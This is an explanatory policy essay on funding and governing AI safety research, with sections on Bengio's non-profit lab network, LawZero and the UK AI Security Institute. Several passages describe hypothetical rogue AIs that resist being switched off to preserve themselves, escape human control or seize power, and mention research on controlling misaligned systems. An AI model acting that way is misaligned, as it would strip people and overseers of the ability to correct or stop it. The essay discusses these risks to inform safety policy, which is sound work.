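# Should one national or multinational body govern and fund AI safety research, and should it be non-profit?

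## The question and the choices it contains

AI safety research is the work of finding, measuring and preventing serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Some researchers work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Others test models for dangerous abilities or look for ways to monitor AI systems in use. Much of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and so also concerns the few companies that build them. The best known of these frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

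Companies, governments and charities all pay for AI safety research, mostly without a common plan. Some scientists and policymakers want to bring more of it under a national or international public body, and some want that body to be a non-profit. Whether this would help depends on what already exists and what the new body would do.

### Who does the research and who pays

AI safety researchers work in different kinds of organisation. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew up a list of 35 labs to collect the field's papers. The list includes companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta), non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR, university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government.

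The money is harder to trace, and the companies' share is the hardest because they rarely separate safety from the rest of their research. Anthropic is a partial exception. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* disclosed how the company divides its compute, the chips and data-centre time needed to train, study and run models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the finding that safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for research in one week of 2026.

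A rough calculation converts that share into dollars. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Paying customers accounted for at most 27–38% of compute spending, according to Gan, and research used an unknown part of the rest. If research used between half and three quarters of the total, safety research used $300–450 million of compute over those three months. This estimate assumes that one week's share held for the whole period, relies on the company's own definition of safety, and excludes salaries. It also can't be applied to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose priorities may differ.

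Others have counted staff or publications instead. In the newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated the number of safety staff and concluded that they "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". *How much of AI labs research is safety* used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers into safety, capabilities and other topics. Counting publications gives a short post the same weight as a year-long project and misses unpublished work.

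Philanthropy is better documented. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists eleven funders whose giving adds up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of the entries are best guesses. The 2025 figure for the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is $400 million and covers only public grants. The $350 million expected from Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, comes from doubling its growth in the first half of the year. The totals count some money twice because funders give to one another, and they include training and policy work as well as research. Even so, giving has grown substantially since 2019, for which *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $40 million. That estimate came from Open Philanthropy's grant database and covered donors in the effective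 altruism movement.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for total government funding. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions one small programme, in which the UK institute offered seed grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million altogether, for projects that protect societal systems from AI-related harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares countries on whether the government has a dedicated funding programme, but not on the programme's size.

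Any percentages for the three groups would therefore be unreliable. The sum above implies that one company spends on safety compute at a rate of $1.2–1.8 billion a year, which is probably of the same order as everything the listed philanthropists expect to give in 2026. A public body with a budget in the tens of millions would be small by comparison.

Some scientists think the total should be far higher. Gardels reports in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, met in Venice in 2024 and called for independent global funds that would eventually reach a third of AI research and development spending. That is much higher than Anthropic's 6%, although the two figures are not directly comparable because Anthropic's is a share of compute, not spending.

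### Four separate choices

The question of whether "one national or multinational body" should govern and fund AI safety research combines several decisions, which a government can make one at a time.

The first choice is between one body and several. A single body can set priorities, avoid paying twice for the same work and bargain with companies from a stronger position. However, its errors or corruption can also bring down the whole arrangement. If the only funder thinks a line of research is hopeless, nobody else can fund the work that might prove it wrong. Philanthropy is already fairly close to having a single funder, since Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the philanthropic dollars that *AI safety funder bulletin* lists for 2025, and it usually finds its grantees through its own research rather than through applications.

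The choice between a national and a multilateral body (one that several states govern jointly) concerns who has a vote. A national body has one budget and one chain of command. In a multilateral body, the members share the costs but have to agree. Some arrangements fall in between, such as a pooled fund, where several contributors pay into a grant programme that one of them runs.

Then there is the question of tasks. A body might pay for research, do research itself, test models or set rules, and these need different things:

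| Task | What the body needs most | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for research | Money and good judgement of proposals | Researchers tailor their work to the funder's taste |
| Doing research | Skilled staff and compute | Companies outbid it for both |
| Testing models | Pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its release | The developer can withdraw voluntary access |
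| Setting rules | Legal authority | Companies lobby it, or move elsewhere |

One advantage of combining the tasks is that people who test models learn which research is missing. But combining them also creates conflicts of interest. A funder with its own laboratory has a reason to favour it, and a tester that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to go easy on that company. The tester's conflict is a common route to capture, in which an institution shifts towards the interests of those it depends on or oversees.

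Existing proposals and assessments often separate governing AI safety research from funding it. The Venice statement, as Gardels reproduces it, calls for an international body to bring national safety authorities together and eventually set standards, and separately for a series of independent research funds. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* treats a national research institution and a public funding programme as separate criteria. A country can therefore reasonably want one body to set the rules and many to fund the research.

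The last choice is legal form. The body could be an office in a ministry, a treaty organisation, a charity or a company. Proposed and existing arrangements combine these choices differently. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, proposes a network of non-profit laboratories, while Britain has a single institute inside government.

### What "non-profit" means

A non-profit is an organisation that may not distribute profits to owners. It can charge for its services, pay high salaries and end the year with a surplus, as long as the surplus stays in the organisation. It need not be public or independent, although people often use the term as if it meant one or the other.

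Whether a body is publicly funded depends on where its money comes from. A company with a government research contract receives public money and can still pay dividends, while a charity funded only by private donations is a non-profit that receives no public money. Whether a body is part of government depends on who controls it. A ministry's research office has no shareholders, but a minister can change its priorities or close it. A non-profit outside government may be protected from such interference.

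Independence is the hardest of these properties to secure, because it requires that neither funders nor the organisations under scrutiny can influence the body's decisions. Non-profit status does not guarantee it. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit, and *AI safety funder bulletin* expects it to give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026. But it also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth depends partly on the success of a company whose products its grantees may need to criticise.

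Anthropic is instead a public-benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally choose a majority of the board. A public-benefit corporation can distribute profits, so Anthropic is not a non-profit, but its rules for appointing directors address independence more directly than a ban on dividends would.

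The ban removes the pressure to earn a return for owners, but donors, ministers and companies that control access to models can still exert pressure.

### Why the world may spend too little on safety

The main economic argument for public money is that safety research is partly a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. A published method for detecting deception in AI models would be an example. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little safety because a company bears the full cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit. Countries have the same problem, since each can wait for another to pay.

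Suppose a research programme costs £100 million and brings £30 million of benefit to each of ten countries. The total benefit of £300 million far exceeds the cost. Yet a country that paid for it alone would lose £70 million, so if each country decides separately, none will pay. In the second column below, only the first country's benefit changes, to £120 million.

| | Ten equal countries | One country gains more |
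|---|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | £100m | £100m |
| Benefit to the first country | £30m | £120m |
| Benefit to each of the other nine | £30m | £30m |
| Total benefit | £300m | £390m |
| First country's result if it pays alone | −£70m | +£20m |

In the first case the countries need an agreement. If all ten pay £10 million, each comes out £20 million ahead. But any one of them would do better by staying out, because the other nine would still find the programme worthwhile and the outsider would get its £30 million benefit without paying. The group can shrink in this way until it has four members, who each pay £25 million and come out only £5 million ahead. If one of those four left, the programme would end, because the remaining three would get £90 million in benefits from a programme that costs £100 million. A shared fund can therefore work without every country, but it needs a way to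 hold its larger contributors to their promises.

In the second case no agreement is necessary, because the first country pays out of self-interest and the other nine benefit for free. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might play this role in AI safety. This is the best economic case for a national body, because a country with a large AI industry, or a great deal to lose, may not need to wait for other countries to agree.

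If that country decides alone, however, it will choose research that suits itself. A second programme might also cost £100 million but bring the large country only £60 million and each of the others £30 million. The large country would not fund it alone, although the total benefit would be £330 million. Blomquist and colleagues add that great powers acting separately may still provoke one another into a race, which would reduce the benefit for everyone.

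How well the argument fits depends on the research. Some safety work pays for itself because customers prefer a reliable model, so companies will fund it without help. Other results stop being public goods once their owner keeps them secret. There may be good reasons to do so. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work also makes AI systems more capable, so sharing it can spread abilities with military uses. The case for public funding is therefore strongest for work that is safe to publish and that no company can profit from.

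### Speed, legitimacy and expertise in national security

Any institution in this field has to do reasonably well on three tests.

Speed matters because AI develops quickly and because early safety research may be worth more than late research. Gan models a developer that divides its compute among customers, research on stronger models and safety research, over the 18 months between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts. The model starts from a 75% chance that humans lose control of AI, a figure that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not offer as an estimate. Raising safety's share of compute from 5% to about 15% throughout the period lowers the chance to 58%. Using more of that compute early, with the same effect on customers, lowers it to 51%, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later risks. The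 numbers depend on the assumptions, but the reasoning is plausible. Under that timetable, an institution that took two years to set up would be ready too late. A body that moves fast enough may have to skip the consultation that leads others to accept it and the vetting that protects secrets.

An institution has legitimacy when those affected by its decisions accept its authority. For AI, that includes people in countries with no frontier developer. Blomquist and colleagues warn that the gap between countries that build frontier AI and those that mainly use it can leave cooperation in the hands of a few decision-makers. Giving more countries a say takes time, though, and shares sensitive findings with more governments.

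Expertise in national security means knowing how weapons programmes, cyber-attacks and espionage work, and being able to handle secret information. A body needs it to judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and to keep the answer secret. But security clearances slow down hiring, and secrecy makes it difficult for outsiders to check the work or trust the people doing it.

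## Bengio's proposal for a network of non-profit laboratories, and LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, published in the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio (2023) proposed several non-profit AI safety laboratories instead of one, with a multilateral organisation above them. Governments would pay most of the cost but would not run the laboratories. Less than two years later he founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that resembles those he proposed.

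### A plan for when regulation fails

Bengio starts from the possibility of a "rogue AI", a powerful system that pursues harmful goals. Terrorists might build one deliberately, or a company might produce one by accident if its system acquired the goal of preserving itself and so resisted attempts to switch it off.

Regulation would reduce the danger, but Bengio doubts it would be enough on its own. Some countries will have weak rules. Companies and armed forces may neglect safety to beat their competitors, criminals will ignore the law, and legislators may act too late because nobody is sure how best to measure catastrophic risks. He considers even a tiny chance of human extinction unacceptable, so he also wants a "Plan B" of research on countermeasures to use once a rogue AI exists.

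Bengio's next, more contentious claim is that people could not hold off an opponent smarter than themselves, such as a system running millions of coordinated cyber-attacks, without AI systems that are also smarter than people. He concludes that somebody has to build these defensive AIs. But nobody knows how to guarantee that such a system is safe, so a defensive AI might itself go rogue. Even a safe one would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Most of the proposal is about containing the dangers that the laboratories building these systems would themselves create.

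A government could reject this step and still want more safety research. It might prefer to fund work on testing models, securing computer networks or preparing for pandemics. Laboratories doing that work would need much less secrecy and compute than those building superhuman defensive AI, so the case for an elaborate network would be weaker.

### How the network would work

Laboratories in a group of democracies would share one mission: to defend humanity safely against rogue AIs. Each would be independent of every government, and its rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. The laboratories would still work closely with member countries' national-security services and AI agencies, which would help deploy the defences.

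An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories and set their governance and safety standards. It might also pool their compute and part of their funding. It would deal with a globally representative body outside the coalition that sets safety rules for all countries, and Bengio suggests a link with an institution such as the United Nations.

The laboratories would not treat all their results alike:

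| Kind of result | Who would receive it |
|---|---|
| Methods of defence against rogue AIs | The network's laboratories, and the agencies that deploy the defences |
| Advances that make AI more capable | The network's laboratories |
| Some safety methods | All countries, including non-democracies |
| Safe and useful applications, for example in medicine | University and company laboratories |

Bengio does not say who would decide which row a result belongs in. The umbrella organisation is the obvious candidate, but that role would give it more power than a coordinator has. One discovery can also fit several rows. For example, a better way to make a model reason reliably might be a safety method, a capability advance and the basis of a medical product.

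### Why several laboratories

Bengio writes in *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* that the plan depends on avoiding a single point of failure and excessive concentration of power, and on strong governance with an international and democratic mandate.

A single point of failure is a part whose error or corruption brings down the whole system. If the world's only advanced laboratory lost control of an AI, no comparable AI could oppose it. The other laboratories in a group that had shared its progress would have AIs at least as capable as the one that was out of control.

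Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory has a 10% chance of a serious accident over some period, and that an accident in one laboratory does not make an accident in another more likely.

| | One laboratory | Five laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one accident | 10% | 41% |
| Chance that every laboratory has an accident | 10% | 0.001% |

Adding laboratories makes an accident more likely, but almost guarantees that some laboratory remains to respond. The network does better than a single laboratory only if the others can contain the damage more than about three times in four. The chance of an uncontained accident would fall from 10% to about 4% if they succeeded nine times in ten, but would rise to about 20% if they succeeded only half the time. Bengio assumes that several good AIs could hold off one bad one of similar strength. That may be wrong if attack is easier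 than defence, as it could be with biological weapons.

Laboratories that share a method also share its mistakes. If all five used a safety technique with a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that would disable them all, the chance that no laboratory could respond would rise from 0.001% to at least 5%. To get the full benefit, the laboratories would need similar capabilities but different methods.

Bengio argues that research goes best when groups pursue their own approaches and share their findings, a mixture of cooperation and competition that he calls "coopetition". His example is deep learning, whose early advances came mainly from a few laboratories. Those laboratories published openly, however, so the example supports variety in research more than it supports a closed network. The example also counts against a single funder.

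Bengio's other main reason for proposing a network is to prevent a concentration of power. He worries that licensing rules could leave only a few laboratories with the right to work on the most dangerous systems, and that the people in charge of them would become dangerously powerful. A national laboratory in a democracy would not solve this, because the democracy might collapse. In a network, the remaining members would have AI of comparable strength and could maintain the balance of power.

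But a member that turned authoritarian would keep everything the others had already shared. Bengio doesn't describe how the coalition would expel such a member or recover its models. The others' advantage would have to come from later discoveries, and they might feel pressure to make them quickly.

The umbrella organisation could also become the single point of failure that the network is meant to avoid. If it made a bad decision, a laboratory that depended on a central fund might have to close, while one with its own national grant could survive. Bengio reduces this risk by limiting the pooling of money to a portion, but he sets no such limit on pooled compute. A laboratory without chips can't train a large model, even if it can pay its staff.

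### Why non-profit, with governments paying

Bengio concedes that a company could probably raise money faster, and from several competing investors. He rejects the for-profit form because those investors would expect rising revenue and push the company to win market share. To stay ahead of its rivals, the company would keep important discoveries to itself, which would slow everyone's work on countermeasures and could leave one company alone with a decisive advance.

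Commercial pressure could also change what researchers build. Bengio gives the example of an AI that cannot act autonomously. It would be safer than an autonomous one but have fewer uses that customers pay for, so a company seeking to dominate the market would have reason to build the autonomous version.

This argument is strong for research that customers don't want, but weaker for products such as monitoring software, which a bank might buy because it makes an AI system safer. A non-profit's founders or directors can also change its structure later, as OpenAI's did when it turned to outside investors. A non-profit laboratory therefore also needs rules that protect its mission and people outside the laboratory who can enforce them.

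A government that funds the laboratories might want to use their AI to strengthen its armed forces, gain an economic advantage over other countries, or suppress political opponents at home. Bengio therefore proposes that several democracies negotiate the funding together and jointly rule out these uses. The network's governance would enforce the agreement.

The remedy relies on each government having a reason to stop the others from taking control. It should work better with more funders, although negotiation will be slower. If two governments pay equal shares, either can threaten to withdraw half the budget, while each of ten could threaten to withdraw only a tenth.

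A coalition of allies is weakest as a check when its members all want the same thing. They might stop one another from exploiting the laboratories yet agree that the network should help them stay ahead of China. Someone outside the group of funders would then have to defend a rule against dominance. Each laboratory would also be in some country whose government could change the law or seize the computers in an emergency, and non-profit status would offer little protection against that.

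### Secrecy and shared advances

Much of the research would be secret. Bengio argues that if the laboratories published their defences, criminals or a rogue AI with internet access could design attacks to get around them. He would withhold advances in capability for similar reasons, and compares the arrangement with military research. By contrast, the founding rules of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, require it to publish its results.

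Secrecy makes it hard for taxpayers to judge whether they are getting anything for their money, and for outside scientists to find mistakes. The network offers a partial answer, because its laboratories could check one another. Scientists at a rival laboratory would have the expertise to understand the work, permission to see it, and perhaps some eagerness to find fault with it. But they would share funders and an umbrella organisation with the people they were checking.

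Bengio calls for "multilateral checks and balances" but does not say who would inspect the laboratories, what parliaments would see, or how an employee could report wrongdoing. Member states could give a few inspectors access to everything and have them report to each national parliament, but the public would still have to trust the inspectors without being able to read their evidence.

The laboratories' own advances might also increase the danger. To build AIs that outclass rogue ones, they would have to make AI more capable, and each laboratory that received an advance would be another place it could be stolen from. If each had a 5% chance of suffering a serious theft in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one among five laboratories would be about 23%. Good security would lower both figures but make collaboration harder.

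Bengio expects the designers of rogue AIs to rely on the latest published research, so unpublished work would keep the defenders ahead. This is plausible if the designers are a terrorist group, but less so if a rogue AI emerges by accident at a frontier developer, which has secret methods of its own and may have far more compute than the whole network. The network would then be behind the system it was meant to stop.

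### Countries outside the coalition

Bengio would restrict the laboratories to democracies because he expects authoritarian governments to make worse decisions about powerful AI. He argues that these governments care mainly about keeping power, and that nobody can correct a dictator who is confidently wrong.

He explains the second point with a comparison from machine learning. A system trained by maximum likelihood picks the single explanation that best fits the data, while a Bayesian system keeps every plausible explanation and gives each a weight. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that a new AI system is safe and 40% likely that it is dangerous. Someone who considers only the likelier explanation will switch it on, but someone who weighs both will see a 40% chance of disaster and wait. Bengio thinks that democratic debate resembles the Bayesian method because it takes many interpretations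 into account.

The comparison describes democracy at its best, and secrecy would undermine it here. If a handful of officials and scientists made the important decisions in secret, most of the people whose views are supposed to improve democratic judgement would be left out.

Excluding countries also creates practical problems. A rogue AI could appear in a country outside the coalition, and computer viruses, as Bengio points out, spread across borders. But an excluded government might refuse to install a defensive system that its rivals had built in secret, fearing that they had hidden a way to spy on it or disable its networks. It might also treat the coalition as a weapons programme and start one of its own.

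Bengio replies that countries excluded from the laboratories could still share in the safety benefits. The umbrella organisation would share some safety methods with every country and work with the global standards body. The connection to the United Nations is also meant to keep a few rich countries from gaining power at the expense of the Global South. This would be fairer than a purely private club, although poorer countries' influence over the standards might not extend to the laboratories.

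In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) emphasizes the international side of the argument more. He describes three catastrophic risks: weak actors who use AI to cause destructive chaos, strong actors who use it to concentrate power, and rogue AIs that escape human control. He argues that because all three risks are global, humanity should manage the most powerful AI as a global public good.

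Measures against one of these risks can worsen another. Publishing powerful models would make it harder for a few governments or companies to monopolise them, but would help weak actors cause chaos. Restricting access to the models would do the reverse. The 2023 network can be read as a compromise in which several institutions have the technology but the public does not. Calling advanced AI a global public good does not settle which institutions should have it. Nor is advanced AI a public good in the economist's sense, since an owner can easily restrict access to a model. Bengio uses the term to describe how people ought to manage AI, and they would still need an institution to do it.

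### LawZero

LawZero became a Canadian non-profit corporation in May 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). It grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded. He launched LawZero publicly that June. LawZero (2026) says its mission is to provide technical solutions for trustworthy, highly capable AI systems that are safe by design, "as a global public good".

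LawZero's main project is Scientist AI. *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) describes the aim as an AI that can reason, analyse information and give evidence-based answers without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero hopes to use it as a guardrail for other advanced models and to help with scientific discovery and the study of AI risks. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) adds that it is meant to have no memory.

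This is close to the non-autonomous AI that Bengio expected companies to neglect, so LawZero is a fair test of his case for non-profit research. But a guardrail is a more limited defence than what he proposed in 2023, because it can restrain only the systems that somebody connects it to, and a terrorist group would not connect it.

LawZero can build its own models without anyone's permission, but it would need frontier developers to cooperate before it could protect people from their models. The Canadian and German funding does not appear to help with this, since Fortin's account of the deal includes no arrangement for access to those models.

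A board of directors governs the organisation. In January 2026, LawZero named six members:

- Maria Eitel, the chair, who founded the Nike Foundation
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- the historian Yuval Noah Harari
- Valérie Pisano, chief executive of Mila
- John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce
- Bengio himself, who is also LawZero's co-president and scientific director

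Stefan Löfven, a former Swedish prime minister, became the first member of a separate Global Advisory Council. The two groups are to oversee strategy and protect the mission.

None of the six directors represents a government that funds LawZero, which is a safeguard. But Bengio sits on the board that oversees his own management, and Pisano leads the institute that LawZero came from. LawZero did not explain in its announcement how future directors would be chosen or who could remove them. The board has international members, but no electorate or group of states gave it the democratic mandate that Bengio asked for in 2023.

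Some of these people know about international security. Cuéllar held senior posts under three US administrations, and Löfven chairs the governing board of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Their published biographies mention no work in intelligence or weapons research, but such experience matters less for a laboratory designing a guardrail than it would for the secret programme in the 2023 plan.

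### What Canada and Germany agreed to pay for

LawZero started with US$30 million from donors, and the total rose to more than US$35 million after the Gates Foundation added a grant of undisclosed size, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. The foundation's grant was for new algorithms and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems).

On 14 February 2026, the digital ministers of Canada and Germany, Evan Solomon and Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration on AI cooperation that named LawZero's field of research as a possible area of joint work. Five days later, Hemmadi reports, Solomon announced that Canada had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. LawZero was planning to grow to more than 200 staff but could not yet say how much money it wanted.

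The amount became public on 16 September 2026 at the ALL IN conference in Montréal, where LawZero (2026) announced a joint commitment of "up to CAD $300 million". This figure is a maximum, not a guaranteed sum, but some news reports left out the words "up to".

Germany and Canada are each to pay half. Germany's share is €100 million, according to UNTERNEHMEN-HEUTE's *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*, an AFP report. Canada's is C$150 million. Germany's digital ministry says the German money will support research and development at LawZero's new German site, an office planned for Berlin.

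LawZero will also use some of the funding to set up computing infrastructure in Canada with Hypertec and 5C, two Canadian data-centre companies, according to Riehl (2026) in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Fortin says that only part of the computing infrastructure will be in Canada. Neither Riehl nor Fortin ties Canada's half of the funding to Canada as firmly as the German ministry ties its half to the German site.

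The news reports describe no other conditions. Neither Fortin nor UNTERNEHMEN-HEUTE gives a schedule of payments, a final year or research targets that LawZero must meet. The schedule would greatly affect how much LawZero could spend on compute each year. At an assumed C$250,000 per employee per year, including overheads, 200 employees would cost C$50 million a year. The full commitment would then cover staff for six years, with nothing left for compute. If it were spread over three years, it would leave C$50 million a year for chips and data centres.

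The sum is large for LawZero but small for the AI industry. If a Canadian dollar is worth about 72 US cents, C$300 million is about US$216 million, roughly six times what donors had reportedly given. That is about 2% of the nearly US$10 billion that Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure each quarter, or about two days' spending. LawZero may be able to demonstrate a new kind of AI on this budget. But the 2023 plan requires defensive AIs to match the most capable models, and LawZero could not afford that unless its method turned out to be vastly cheaper.

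Canada is nevertheless committing a large sum to LawZero, which it does not control. Baker McKenzie's *Canada Federal Government Releases Refreshed National AI Strategy* lists $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the government's own model evaluation body. Canada's share of the LawZero commitment could be three times as large, although the two sums may cover different periods.

### Insulation from governments and sovereign capacity

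LawZero says its non-profit structure is meant to keep it "insulated from market and government pressures, which risk compromising AI safety", as quoted by Riehl. In a statement on the funding, Solomon described Scientist AI as a homegrown innovation that would strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity" and help build the next generation of AI "on Canadian terms".

Sovereign capacity, the ability to develop and run AI without depending on foreign companies or governments, has been part of the partnership from the beginning. The Government of Canada announced the February declaration together with a Sovereign Technology Alliance, which is supposed to reduce "strategic technology dependencies" and bring shared economic benefits. The government also pairs safety with sovereignty in *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Hogg (2026), in *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power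 AI bet looks like*, describes the alliance as a bet by middle powers, countries with influence but less power than the United States or China.

The two descriptions can both be true. In 2023 Bengio objected to military and economic dominance, and a country can want its own data centres without trying to dominate anyone. Domestic infrastructure might protect LawZero, since a foreign cloud company could not cut it off. Canada and Germany also have relatively little to lose if LawZero criticises the leading frontier developers, which are American.

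Conflict between LawZero and the Canadian government would arise over particular decisions. LawZero might want to give Scientist AI to every country, while the government wanted Canadian companies to have it first. LawZero might also find cheaper compute abroad, or conclude that a system the government had bought for its civil service was unsafe. LawZero's non-profit status would not stop a minister from withholding its next payment.

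If both governments paid in full and donors gave nothing more, public money would make up about 86% of LawZero's funding, with about 43% from each. Losing either would severely harm LawZero. Two funders still give more protection than one, especially if they want different things. But the German condition reduces this protection, because LawZero can't simply use German money to replace Canadian money at its headquarters. Both governments also want national capacity, so neither has an obvious reason to restrain the other on that point.

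LawZero could strengthen its position by publishing its funding agreements, including the grounds on which a government may stop paying. A multi-year grant that ministers could cancel only for misconduct would protect LawZero from political pressure much better than one they reviewed every year.

### Which parts of the 2023 design exist

LawZero is a single laboratory rather than the network Bengio proposed, but it already has some of the features he wanted for the network.

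| Part of the 2023 design | Position after the September 2026 announcement |
|---|---|
| Non-profit laboratory outside government | Exists |
| Governments pay most of the cost | Promised, up to the ceiling |
| Several democracies agree on the funding | Two have done so |
| Several independent laboratories | One organisation, with an office planned in Berlin |
| Umbrella organisation with common rules | None reported |
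| Pooled compute | None reported; LawZero is acquiring its own |
| Ban on use for military or economic dominance | Not among the reported conditions |
| Link to a globally representative body | None reported |

The Berlin office will not be independent of the Montréal headquarters. It will have the same directors and scientific leader, and presumably the same approach to safety, so if Scientist AI fails, both offices will have been working on it. Separate laboratories with rival ideas would protect better against that risk, and C$300 million might have paid for several small ones. However, none of them could have bought much compute, a serious drawback when the research requires training large models.

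The closest thing to an umbrella organisation is the Sovereign Technology Alliance, but the governments created it to strengthen their technology and economies, while Bengio wanted an organisation that would protect the laboratories from such national interests. Solomon did adopt part of Bengio's reasoning at ALL IN. UNTERNEHMEN-HEUTE reports the minister's view that no country could take on such a project alone, and that Canada and Germany would develop AI "with our values". Those are the values of two wealthy democracies, and the agreement gives no formal voice to the poorer countries that Bengio hoped to include through the United Nations.

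The parts of Bengio's plan that exist are those that needed the least agreement among states. He published the plan in September 2023, and LawZero was a legal entity 20 months later. Private donations allowed it to start hiring and research without waiting for a government. Large-scale public funding took three years, until September 2026, even though it required only two friendly countries to agree on one recipient. An umbrella organisation with binding rules would need more countries to agree, and on much more than who receives funding.

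## The UK AI Security Institute, a national body inside government

Britain created a public body for AI safety research within months. It didn't have to negotiate a treaty with other states, and it didn't need an act of Parliament because it put the body inside a ministry. The AI Security Institute now tests frontier models, does its own research and awards grants. It doesn't make rules, and it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

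### From Safety to Security

In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a Downing Street meeting that year between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even the company heads. In November 2023 he launched the AI Safety Institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, and it took over the taskforce's work.

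The institute's original remit ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, changed "Safety" in the name to "Security". He said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

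The mandate changed less than the new name suggests. A month later, the AI Security Institute set out its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. Its research areas still include alignment, ways to control misaligned systems, and AI's influence on people's views. Kyle had removed some social harms from the mandate but kept the most extreme risks. He did not need a vote in Parliament to do this, so a later minister could remove loss of control just as easily.

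### Staff, money and legal form

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes the institute as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A directorate is a division of a ministry with no separate legal existence, and its director answers to ministers. The institute has a chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and an advisory board that includes Yoshua Bengio. Unlike the directors of a charity, they cannot overrule a minister.

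On its website, the AI Security Institute says it was designed "like a startup in the government". It has more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders have included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. To compete for technical talent, it adds an allowance to the normal civil-service salary. It has advertised senior research posts at up to about £145,000 in total, but companies still pay more. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) nevertheless credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government, and cites the civil-service regulator's account of urgent specialist recruitment.

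The institute receives £66 million (about $89 million) per financial year. It also has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other users. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Yet its annual funding is between a fifth and a third of what Anthropic may spend on safety compute in three months.

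On 23 October 2026 the government promised another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives no period for the extra money, so the institute's growth is hard to estimate. If the institute spent the £120 million in one year, its budget would nearly triple to £186 million. Spread over four years, the money would add £30 million a year, a 45% increase.

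### What the tests and research have produced

The institute's testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping an attacker break into a computer network, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop people from using them. In late 2024 they worked with their US counterparts to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the ministry's annual report, say that pre-deployment tests have uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. A developer can fix such a flaw before criminals start looking for it, but readers cannot tell from the total how serious the flaws were or how many the developers fixed.

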